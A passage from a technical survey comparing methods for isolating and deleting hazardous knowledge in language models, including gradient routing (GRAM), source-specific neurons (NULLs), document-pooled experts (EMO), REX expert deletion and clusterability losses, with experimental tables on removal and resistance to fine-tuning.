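The compute ratio is this number for the model under test, divided by the same number for the finished ordinary model. Suppose A is 10, s₀ is 0, α is 0.1, and ordinary training lasts 10,000 steps. The ordinary model finishes with a loss of 3.98. A model with a loss of 4.27 corresponds to about 5,000 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.5. A loss only 7% higher is equivalent to half as much training. The curve has no lower limit, so a model that does better than the ordinary one gets a ratio above 1.

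The first probability determines how well GRAM isolates a domain. In the stories experiment, when the core never learned from the special topics, the model scored 0.90 on general stories. On the special topics, it scored 0.88 with their modules on and 0.69 with them off. When the core always learned from those topics, the three scores rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89, so the model also kept more of the capability the developer wants to remove after the modules were turned off.

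The second probability deals with the co-adaptation that Ghosal and colleagues observed. When modules never saw general text, the core scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the module interfered. When a module was always on during general training, the core learned to rely on it and scored 0.79 with every module off. For probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scored about 0.93 whether every module was off or one was on.

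### Removal when every label is present

The stories experiment, with its four deletable modules, used two million short stories and a model with 26 million parameters. The other 44 topics served as general data. Roland and colleagues compared the model with five filtered models, one trained on the general stories alone and four trained on those plus one special topic. They also compared it with several cheaper methods:

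- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) starts from a model trained only on general data and freezes it. It then trains a small add-on, or adapter, for each topic. The adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner matrices.
- Branching starts from the same kind of model but fine-tunes a complete copy for each topic.
- MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about forget data.
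- DEMix is an older modular design that gives each domain a module of equal size and has no shared feed-forward core.

The table shows average compute ratios. The last column is the ratio on removed topics after fine-tuning on 128 sequences from each:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
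| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Branching | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering in every column and needed one training run, while filtering needed five. MaxEnt lost almost all of its effect after fine-tuning. LoRA had lower figures on removed topics, but its model was also worse on general stories, so the lower figures do not show better removal. DEMix failed because each of its modules had to learn basic English from its own small share of the data, which is a good reason to use a shared core.

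Sample outputs show what removal means in this setting. One prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the module for alien stories on, GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien. With the module off, the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields.

Stories grouped by topic are an easy test of access control and don't closely resemble virology papers. For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core. The general data included papers prepared in the same way as the virology papers, so a model without virology would not do badly on virology text just because the format was unfamiliar.

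GRAM again performed about as well as the filtered models on general, retained and removed data. The virology module also worked at partial strength. As Roland and colleagues raised its weight in the formula above from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while general performance stayed the same.

Roland and colleagues also measured the loss on individual words in a sentence about how the herpes virus lies dormant in the body. Deleting the module raised the loss on words like "latency", "expression" and "viral" and had almost no effect on ordinary words. They chose the sentence to illustrate the effect, so it is not independent evidence.

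For each removed domain, Roland and colleagues tested elicitation by fine-tuning each model on a little over 1% of the text that the ordinary model had seen. They ran up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM resisted elicitation about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning mostly undid MaxEnt's removal.

### What the masks add to adapters

With complete labels, LoRA performed about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter experiment. This is a serious objection to gradient routing, because LoRA is simpler. The developer filters the data, trains one general model, freezes it and adds an adapter for each domain. The frozen model never learns from the labelled forget data and cannot come to depend on an adapter, so the method needs no masks or random switching. But LoRA needs the same labels, so its success is not a reason to avoid using them.

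Roland and colleagues reply that their experiment suited LoRA. Each domain had little data and the models were trained on it only briefly, whereas adapters may lack the capacity to learn from a much larger dataset. They also trained four versions of a smaller model, combining each training procedure with each kind of add-on, either a low-rank adapter or a small module. The kind of add-on made little difference. The training procedure made more, so GRAM's value depends on whether learning a domain alongside everything else works better than adding it at the end.

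With all four domains on at once, however, LoRA became worse on every kind of data, while GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same. GRAM's result is surprising because its modules were never all on together during training, and Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation. They note a practical benefit, which is that four modules that combine freely give 16 versions of the model from one training run, while filtering would need 16 runs.

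Using more modules also seems feasible. On the stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of special topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their total share of the data at 20%. General performance stayed near 0.88 and performance on retained topics near 0.90. The ratio on removed topics ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and rose modestly with the number of topics. GRAM's other advantage over LoRA appears when labels are missing.

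### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. Domain text always amounted to 1% of the general text. They kept virology and removed the other three domains.

At every size, GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, and fine-tuning restored less. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics text mostly by learning general English, which a filtered model learns as well. A large model already knows general English, so more of its improvement comes from learning the physics.

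The trend is encouraging, but the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and ordinary models also improve with size. Roland and colleagues say that larger models are still better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms. The absolute level matters most for a hazardous capability, since an attacker does not care how much better the complete model would have been.

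The largest model also had an anomaly. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than the trend predicted, and Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in the training code. Large models compute each update from many small batches. In GRAM's smaller models, all the batches in one update had followed the same route. At 5 billion parameters, each update mixed batches with different routes, while the code kept their gradients apart. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, this change raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely affected removal:

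| 200 million parameters, new code | General | Retained domains | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| LoRA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Roland and colleagues compensated for the old code in the smaller models by training GRAM on domain text three or four times as often, and they kept this adjustment for the largest model. They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes. The general trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters is probably sound, but GRAM's exact position relative to LoRA is less certain. In the 200-million-parameter comparison, GRAM kept more of what it was supposed to keep than LoRA did, but removed less of what it was supposed to remove.

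### After pretraining, and before it

All of these results come from models trained only to predict text. Developers then train such models to follow instructions and behave well, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Nobody has tested this for GRAM or for LoRA used in this way. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning as an open problem and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models.

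A related weakness is that both Roland and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues rely on loss, which usually predicts practical ability but does not measure it directly. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. Removing a module could in principle leave a model that predicts virology papers poorly but can still help with some dangerous step.

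All three methods require developers to name the hazard in advance. A developer can hedge by giving modules to many domains, including some that seem harmless, and the experiment with 20 topics suggests that this need not have major drawbacks. But this does not help with a capability that nobody thought to list.

Roland and colleagues accept this limitation because they doubt that specialization without labels is reliable. They cite evidence that mixture-of-experts models tend to send a given task to a few experts, which helps with fine-tuning, but they say this does not separate domains dependably. They also cite the clusterability loss's failure to make clusters more specialized. If clusters do not specialize, a developer who finds a hazard later has no single cluster to delete, so being able to wait helps little. But Roland and colleagues did not train a model with a clusterability loss,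 so their preference rests on results from other models and tasks.

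## The case for partial supervision

It is possible to label only some of the data, and researchers did this for a simpler problem, clustering, more than twenty years ago. The usual method, k-means, sorts data points into k groups, starting from k randomly placed centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. A bad start can produce poor groups, so *Semi-Supervised Clustering by Seeding* (Basu, Banerjee and Mooney, 2002) used a few labelled points to place the starting centres. In a second version, the labelled points also had to stay in their groups during the later steps. Both versions had advantages over random starts and over COP-KMeans, an older algorithm that enforces rules about pairs of points. *Active Semi-Supervision for Pairwise Constrained Clustering* (2004), by the same researchers, also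 uses pairwise rules, which either put two points in the same group (must-link) or keep them apart (cannot-link).

A similar compromise is possible for neural networks, because training data contains much information that nobody has to add by hand. The developer usually knows where each document begins and ends, and often who published it, and an algorithm can find texts that resemble each other. The developer could use this information to shape the clusters during training, and use hazard labels only for a small seed set or to find the right cluster at the end. This keeps much of the flexibility of the label-free approach, and should tie the clusters more closely to subject matter than a clusterability loss does, since that loss is computed from the weights alone. The main risk is that clusters shaped by documents, publishers or topics will not match the hazard that someone later wants to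 remove.

### Document boundaries

The document boundaries that Ryan Wang, Akshita Bhagia and Sewon Min use in *EMO* act as must-link rules for words. In an ordinary mixture of experts, a component called the router gives each expert a probability for each word, and the k experts with the highest probabilities process that word. Neighbouring words can go to entirely different experts. EMO adds a step that makes all the words in a document choose from the same pool of d experts:

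pool = the d experts with the highest value of (1/T) × sum over all words t of pₜ(i)

Here T is the number of words in the document and pₜ(i) is the router's probability for expert i on word t. For this document, experts outside the pool get a probability of zero, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up so that they add up to 1:

new pₜ(i) = pₜ(i) ÷ (sum of pₜ(j) over all experts j in the pool)

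Each word then goes to its k most probable experts within the pool. Consider a document of three words in a model with four experts, a pool of two, and one expert per word:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Word 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Word 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

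The pool consists of experts 1 and 3. In an ordinary mixture, word 2 would go to expert 2. Here its probabilities become 0.25 for expert 1 and 0.75 for expert 3, so it goes to expert 3.

The pool rule conflicted with a penalty that developers of mixtures normally add to make the router use all experts about equally. When computed over only a few documents at a time, this penalty pushes the words of each document towards many experts, which is the opposite of what the pool rule does. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore computed it over a much larger batch, so that the experts' workload evened out across documents rather than within each one.

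They also drew a new pool size at random for each document. With a fixed pool of 32 experts, a test model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when it used 32 experts, but 33.6% when it used all 128. With random pool sizes, the scores were 37.0% and 38.1%.

The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for any token, and it trained on a trillion tokens. With all its experts available, it did about as well as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data. It scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and slightly lower on four other sets of tests.

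To test modularity, Wang, Bhagia and Min divided the exam questions by subject. For each subject, they used a small set of questions to rank the experts by average router probability, and kept only the top ones. With a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, while the ordinary mixture lost about 10. With an eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. Since guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a 10-point loss would be more than half of the ordinary mixture's gain over guessing. Five labelled example questions were usually enough to choose the experts.

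They also tried adding the pool rule late, by training an ordinary mixture on a trillion tokens and applying the rule only to a final 50 billion. The table gives average MMLU scores:

| Experts kept | Pool rule throughout | Pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

A developer with a finished mixture could therefore make it somewhat modular, but would get less than by using the rule from the start.

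The experts also specialised differently. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped words by the experts that processed them, the ordinary mixture's groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions or definite articles. EMO's groups corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, or film and music reviews, even though the model was trained without subject labels.

### Keeping a subset and deleting one

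These results show that a small group of experts is sufficient for answering questions on a subject, but removing the capability requires that the group also be necessary. If the model can answer biology questions almost as well with 32 experts as with all 128, it might also be able to answer them with the other 96, and deleting the 32 would then remove little. Biology knowledge could also be stored in the attention layers and the one expert that is always active, which don't belong to any pool.

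Wang, Bhagia and Min did not test deletion, but they mention it as a future possibility and suggest that a developer might switch off biomedical experts where there is a risk of misuse. On MMLU's miscellaneous questions, which do not belong to a single subject, 32 of EMO's experts did worse than a 32-expert mixture trained from scratch, which suggests that the subsets lack something. They see this as evidence that abilities are localized in particular groups of experts. But biology could still be present in several places even if a subset lacks many subjects.

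Deletion tests on other mixture-of-experts models give mixed results. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks individual neurons inside the experts by their importance for each domain. Deleting the top 10% for a domain caused a large drop in performance on that domain's tasks, while deleting the same number of unimportant neurons caused a small one. This shows that the top neurons are necessary, but they can include neurons that other domains also need, so it does not show that they can be removed without harming those domains. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) is more discouraging. It tested a 218-billion-parameter model by masking experts, and most of the apparent modularity disappeared. Neither model was trained with EMO's pool rule, so EMO could do better, but its routing patterns alone do not show that it would.

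### The source of each text

A method for unlearning individual sources comes closer to what is needed for removal, because its developers did test switching off parts of the model. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give every source its own combination of neurons and call the resulting models NULLs. A source can be a single document, a publisher or a group of related documents.

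Each feed-forward layer has a shared backbone of neurons that are active for all text, plus a pool of neurons called sinks. In the Wikipedia experiment, the backbone had 500 neurons and the pool had 8,000. Each article counted as a separate source and used 100 sinks. The software chose them with a random number generator seeded with the article's title, so the same title always gave the same sinks. It multiplied the outputs of the other 7,900 sinks by zero, so they neither contributed to the prediction nor learned from the article.

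About six million articles can share 8,000 sinks because the number of possible combinations of sinks is enormous. Two articles have only 1.25 sinks in common on average. The original form of gradient routing would need a separate set of neurons for each article.

Both the backbone and an article's sinks can learn from the article, and nobody marks which facts are specific to it. Ghosal and colleagues explain the separation by interference:

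1. Suppose a fact appears in only one article. Whenever the model trains on that article, the backbone and the article's 100 sinks all receive gradients that help them learn the fact.
2. Between those occasions, the backbone receives updates from millions of other articles, which partly undo what it learned. Each sink is active for only 1 article in 80, or about 75,000 articles, so it suffers much less interference.
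3. The sinks therefore learn the fact first. Once the model predicts it well, the loss on it is low and the backbone has little left to learn.
4. Updates from other articles gradually erase whatever trace of the fact the backbone still has.

A fact that appears in many articles has a different fate. The backbone keeps receiving updates that reinforce it, so the fact settles there.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with a model of one billion parameters. They turned factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and measured

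truth ratio = likelihood of the correct answer ÷ average likelihood of plausible wrong answers

with an adjustment for the length of the answers. They counted a ratio above 1 as knowing the fact. To unlearn an article, they used the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. The truth ratio of most facts specific to the article then fell almost to zero, while facts shared with other articles were largely unaffected. Some article-specific facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could also work those out. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed specific ones.

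The number of sinks per article mainly affected how much the model learned. On a quarter of Wikipedia, raising the number from 50 to 250 increased the average truth ratio for article-specific facts from about 1 to 5.8, but did not consistently affect how well those facts could be removed. Letting articles share more of their sinks caused slight leakage into the backbone.

### When the hazard is spread over many sources

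Shared facts survive removal, which is useful for copyright or privacy requests but a problem for virology. The important facts about a dangerous virus probably appear in hundreds of papers. If each paper is a separate source, those facts end up in the backbone, and switching off all the papers' sinks would remove only the facts that appear in a single paper.

Permanent deletion has another problem, which follows from the size of the pool. Never using a source's sinks is enough if the developer runs the model on its own computers, but someone who downloads the weights could switch those sinks on again. To prevent this, the developer would have to set the sinks' weights to zero. Each article uses 1/80 of the pool, so after deleting n randomly chosen articles,

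remaining share of the pool = (79/80)ⁿ

This falls to about half after 55 deletions and 8% after 200. Deleting one article would hardly affect the others, but deleting a few hundred would destroy most of the model's article-specific knowledge.

Both problems are smaller if the whole hazardous topic is one source with one set of sinks. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter books. They trained another one-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and all seven books. An algorithm divided the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, and the books formed one more cluster. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web text alone.

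With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model predicted text from the books about as well as the comparison model did. When prompted with the opening words of the first book, it continued with text about a city council considering an offer. An automated search for prompts that would make the model recite the books worked no better on it than on the comparison model. Fine-tuning on part of the books restored the rest at about the same speed in both models. An ordinary unlearning method lost its effect within 10 steps of fine-tuning. On four general benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0% and a standard model averaged 55.5%.

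This is good evidence that sinks can remove a whole topic, but the experiment had an advantage that a developer worried about virology might lack. Ghosal and colleagues knew exactly which texts were the Harry Potter books and put them all in one cluster. An algorithm that clusters papers by meaning might put some virology with vaccines and some with veterinary medicine. Ghosal and colleagues say that the choice of sources before training determines what can be removed afterwards, and that removal requests that do not match a source are an unsolved problem. A developer could let an algorithm form the clusters, then use a few labels to check whether the virology had ended up in a single cluster. If the clusters are fixed before training, the developer would need to check them before training too.

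### Routing by discovered topics

*Learn to be Unlearned*, from the CISPA research centre, also groups texts by meaning, but uses the groups to mask gradients and then applies ordinary unlearning to a single block of weights. On two standard unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, this consistently left models more useful than existing methods did, but forgetting was only about as effective and the remaining privacy risk was about the same. The approach might also be hard to convert into a deletion method because every block helps with every prediction, so the blocks could come to depend on one another, as the designated neurons and the rest did in the earlier experiments of Ghosal and colleagues. NULLs reduce this risk because each sink is off for most of the training data.

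Clustered routing still needs someone or something to group the data. Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, keep human domain labels for that job and let training choose the location. They divide each weight matrix into small groups and compare the gradients that different domains produce for each group. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Each group of weights then gets several scores:

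shared score = average cosine similarity over all pairs of domains

score for one domain = (size of that domain's gradient ÷ total size of all domains' gradients) − average cosine similarity with the other domains

If three domains produce unrelated gradients of sizes 6, 1 and 1, the group scores 0 as shared and 6/8 = 0.75 for the first domain. Training gradually assigns the group mostly to the first domain, and the group then learns mainly from that domain's text. Meng and colleagues want to improve models that learn from mixed data, and they report that the method forms identifiable modules. The method needs a domain label on every training example, so it saves no labelling, but a developer would not have to guess in advance how much of the network to set aside for virology, or which part.

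### Starting experts off with a few examples

Seeding has a direct counterpart in language models. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divide the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts each, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They chose these four because neuroscientists have identified corresponding networks in the human brain. The training has three stages:

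1. Train only the experts, on a small curated dataset that gives each one a starting role.
2. Freeze the experts and train the router on the same dataset, so that it learns which expert to choose.
3. Train the whole model on a large, ordinary set of instructions and answers.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the experts kept their roles through the third stage, even though it could change every weight. In Llama-based models with one and three billion parameters, social questions still went mainly to the social expert and arithmetic to the logic expert. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. On two broader benchmarks, some groups of tasks depended on a particular expert and others drew on several.

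This is encouraging for partial supervision, because a small set of examples influenced where a much larger amount of training took effect, and the test involved actual deletion. But arithmetic and social reasoning are much easier to tell apart than virology and immunology. The models had also finished pretraining before the experts got their roles. A drop in benchmark scores does not show that the knowledge is gone from the rest of the model. Showing that would take an elicitation test.

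### Combining the two losses

A developer could also combine the two main proposals directly. The developer would divide the network into k clusters, reserve one for virology and train with the loss

total loss = cross-entropy − λC + μA

C is clusterability, the share of squared connection weight inside clusters, and λ and μ are constants. A measures how much of the network's response to virology occurs in the wrong place. One simple definition is

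A = sum of squared outputs of neurons outside the reserved cluster ÷ sum of squared outputs of all neurons

averaged over text labelled as forget data. If four clusters of equal size respond equally to virology text, A is 0.75. If only the reserved cluster responds, A is 0. On all other text, the developer leaves this term out.

The clusterability term weakens the connections between the reserved cluster and the others, which should make deleting that cluster less harmful. It also separates the clusters with no assigned role, so the developer might be able to delete one of them later if it happened to specialize in an unforeseen hazard. But the term does not push virology into any particular cluster.

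The labelled term supplies that preference. A modest amount of labelled text might be enough to establish the reserved cluster's role, much as a few seeds do in k-means. The two terms could also help each other. When connections are strong within clusters and weak between them, activity that starts in the reserved cluster tends to stay there from layer to layer, so it should be easier to keep A low.

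However, A could be low even if the other clusters learn virology, because they could also learn to stay inactive whenever the text resembles the labelled examples. The knowledge would then be suppressed but still in the network, and a short fine-tuning run might bring it back. To guard against this, the developer could replace the activity penalty with a penalty on updates, or use both. The simplest way to penalize updates is a gradient mask. A literal penalty on the size of the gradients would require calculating second derivatives, which takes much more computation.

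Even with a mask, the combined loss could isolate the reserved cluster too well. Predicting a virology paper requires knowledge of English and general biology. The clusterability term makes it hard for the reserved cluster to get this knowledge from other clusters, and the labelled term discourages those clusters from responding to virology text at all. The reserved cluster would have to relearn it from virology text alone, which is roughly why DEMix did so badly in the experiments of Roland and colleagues. GRAM and NULLs address this problem with a shared core that is active for all text. A hybrid could exempt such a core from both terms, but the core would then probably learn some virology.

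Cloud and colleagues needed both a labelled mask and a label-free penalty to separate their two sets of digits, which is some evidence that the two work better together than separately. But their penalty did not act on connections between clusters, so the result supports the general idea of combining them more than it supports this particular loss.

### Penalties and masks in large models

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply a method similar to the labelled half of the hybrid at a realistic scale. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, they try to move hazardous knowledge into new experts that a developer can delete. Their method, REX, starts from a trained mixture-of-experts model, so it needs hazard labels only for a later round of training. It does not reward clusterability, because the model is already divided into experts.

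REX first adds eight experts to each layer by copying the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does, and it weakens the originals. In the next round of training, masks let hazardous text update only the new experts and the router. Masks also prevent general text from using or updating the new experts, so the original experts learn to work without them.

Two penalties on the router do a job similar to that of A. If z is the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts, the first penalty is

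λₕ × max(0, τₕ − z) on hazardous text

λₛ × max(0, z − τₛ) on general text

The first penalty is zero as long as the new experts receive at least a share τₕ of hazardous text and at most a share τₛ of general text. The second penalty keeps the new experts' scores on general text below the level at which the router would select them.

Jin and colleagues tested the parts separately on a model called Intern-S2. They measured hazardous biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 83.4%. These are the scores after deleting the new experts:

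| Training method | WMDP-Bio | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Masks on hazardous text only | 68.4% | 83.3% |
| Also excluding new experts from general text | 70.2% | 83.6% |
| Masks on hazardous text and router penalties | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| All three | 64.3% | 82.3% |

The penalties improved removal by 2.5 points without the exclusion rule and by 5.9 points with it, and lowered general knowledge by about one point. The deleted experts contained a disproportionate amount of the hazardous knowledge. When Jin and colleagues instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts, the score stayed at about 79%, compared with 64.3%. But 64.3% is still far above guessing, so most of the knowledge remained elsewhere in the model.

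REX therefore adds a clean-up step, which applies the unlearning method RMU to the remaining weights. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material taken out. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for three models:

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Deletion only | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
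| Clean-up only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Deletion and clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Clean-up only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Deletion and clean-up, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts attached, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

In the last row, the developer starts from the same cleaned-up models, puts the new experts back for instruction training, and deletes them just before release. During that training, hazard-related updates go mainly to the new experts. This is useful because developers nearly always train a model further after pretraining. The approach also suits developers who need to serve vetted laboratories, because the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 model scored 80.8% with the new experts attached, close to the original.

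For a model with public weights, the row above it matters more, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it after the experts are deleted. In that row, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 score almost the same as they do after deletion alone. Ordinary fine-tuning undid nearly all of the clean-up, even though it used no life-science text, while the effect of deletion lasted.

By that measure, deletion removed only between a sixth and a third of the original models' advantage over guessing. Pretraining had already spread the knowledge through the network, including the attention parts, which REX kept frozen while moving knowledge into the new experts. A combined loss applied from the first step of pretraining would avoid this problem, but it would need labels for at least some of the hazardous text in the pretraining corpus.

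## Do separately wired clusters learn separate abilities?

The label-free approach and the combined loss both depend on separately wired clusters learning separate abilities. Golechha and colleagues gave two different answers within six months about whether they do.

The February 2025 version of *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, which had a different title, reported that clusters in a network trained on CIFAR-10 had specialized in different classes of photograph. The July revision compares the clustered networks with networks trained without the clusterability loss. The ordinary networks were just as specialized, so the revision withdrew the claim.

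### One cluster on, one cluster off

The evidence came from two tests that Golechha and colleagues had already used in 2024. The first checks whether the network still recognizes a class with only one cluster switched on, and the second checks whether it fails on the class with only that cluster switched off.

For removal the second result matters more, because a cluster that is sufficient for a class may not be necessary for it.

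These tests would probably give uneven results even without the clusterability loss, because any block of neurons is likely to matter more for some classes than for others. If someone assigned the neurons of an ordinary network to clusters at random, each class would still have a cluster whose deletion hurt it most. Only a comparison with ordinary networks can show whether the loss makes the results more uneven.

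### Language models

Chemistry, as a domain of knowledge, is a closer match to virology than photographs of ships are. For the July revision, Golechha and colleagues applied the clusterability loss to Gemma, an open language model from Google, using a chemistry dataset. This is the nearest published test of whether clusterability alone can give a domain of knowledge its own cluster. As with the image classifiers, the clustered model was no more specialized than one trained without the loss. But Gemma had already learned a good deal of chemistry in pretraining, so the experiment is better evidence about dividing up a finished model than about training one with clusters from the start.

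The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues took examples that the complete model got right and reran them with only one of the model's four clusters switched on, trying each in turn. The ordinary model got about 30% of these examples wrong whichever cluster was on, compared with only about 1% for the clustered model.

The paper explains these counts in two opposite ways. In the main text, the count is the number of clusters an example needs, so a count of one would mean that a single cluster handles it. In the appendix, a count of one means that one cluster failed and each of the other three could handle the example alone. If the main text is right, a developer could remove the ability by deleting one cluster, but if the appendix is right, deleting any one cluster would leave at least two that could still handle the example.

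The appendix describes the calculation step by step, so the second reading is probably right. If so, clustering made GPT-2's clusters more self-sufficient but also more redundant, and removal requires less redundancy.

Pythia-70m became almost completely clusterable, yet the revised paper's overall finding is that clustered models were no more specialized than ordinary ones.

The revision kept the claim that clustered networks have smaller circuits. Circuits in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had 33% to 90% more parameters than those in clustered networks, depending on the class. But every circuit took up about 1% of the network or less, so the circuits for all ten classes could fit in one cluster, and making them smaller does not force them into different clusters. The clustered transformer that learned modular addition also seemed to learn the same algorithm that earlier researchers had found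 in an ordinary one.

### Making modules compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, leave the weights alone and control which part of the network each input uses. They divide a layer into modules and let only one of them process each image. The network chooses the module by the strength of its response, so nobody has to say which images belong where. The steps for each image are:

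1. Compute the energy E of each module, which is the square root of the sum of its neurons' squared outputs.
2. Turn the energies into probabilities: q for module k = exp(Eₖ/τ) ÷ sum of exp(Eⱼ/τ) over all modules j. The constant τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most active module.
3. Keep the module with the highest energy and set the outputs of the others to zero.

Since the other modules contribute nothing to the prediction, the classification loss updates only the winning module in that layer, so the network's own selection of a module acts as a gradient mask.

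An additional term in the loss rewards confident choices and balanced use of the modules. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(q) = −(sum of qₖ × ln qₖ over all modules k)

routing loss = average of H(q) over the images − H(average of q over the images)

total loss = classification loss + α × routing loss

The first part of the routing loss is low when the network clearly assigns each image to one module. The second part is meant to keep the network from sending every image to the same module. This could otherwise happen because a module with a slight early advantage gets more images, learns more from them and increases its advantage.

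Suppose there are four modules and τ is 1. An image that produces energies of 6, 1, 1 and 1 gives the first module a probability of 0.98, and the entropy is 0.12. If all four energies are equal, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. Three kinds of network then have these routing losses:

| | Average entropy per image | Entropy of the average | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image favours any module | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
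| Every image strongly favours module 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Each module strongly attracts a quarter of the images | 0.12 | 1.39 | −1.27 |

Only the third network gains anything from the extra term. The routing loss uses no class labels, although the classification loss still does.

Rossigneux and Haroun also let the modules compete for neurons. Each module has an adjustable width, and the total width is fixed, so one module can grow only if others shrink. This had little effect on accuracy but made the modules more specialized.

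For the main comparison, they trained a small image classifier on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and divided one layer into four modules. They then measured the mutual information between an image's class and its module:

information = sum over all classes c and modules k of p(c, k) × ln[p(c, k) ÷ (p(c) × p(k))]

Here p(c, k) is the share of images that belong to class c and go to module k. The information is zero if the class and the module are independent, and 1.39 if the class always determines the module and the four modules get equal shares. In networks without routing, the module with the highest energy counted as the chosen one.

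| Training | Accuracy | Information shared by class and module |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |

The clusterability loss barely changed the information, and the difference from ordinary training was within the variation between runs. This independently supports the July revision. Competition increased the information about eighteenfold and reduced accuracy by one percentage point. The modules also corresponded to recognizable groups, such as dogs and vehicles. Classes from the same broad group shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

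The comparison favours competition, however, because the routing loss directly rewards module choices that carry information about the image, and some of that information very likely concerns its class. Deleting modules is a test that depends less on what the loss rewards.

### What deletion does to competing modules

Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that its images chose most often. They then deleted one module at a time and compared the loss of accuracy on the module's own classes with the loss on all other classes. The classifier has three hidden layers after its image-processing part, and they tested the second and third. The losses are in percentage points:

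| Training | Layer | Own classes | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Clusterability loss | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Competition | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Clusterability loss | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Competition | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

In the second layer, the gap for competing modules is barely larger than the gap in an ordinary network, despite the huge difference in information. Deleting a module harmed other classes about half as much as in the ordinary network, but they still lost 11 points, which is a large drop for classes that should have survived. The class only partly determines the module, so many images from other classes probably used the deleted module too.

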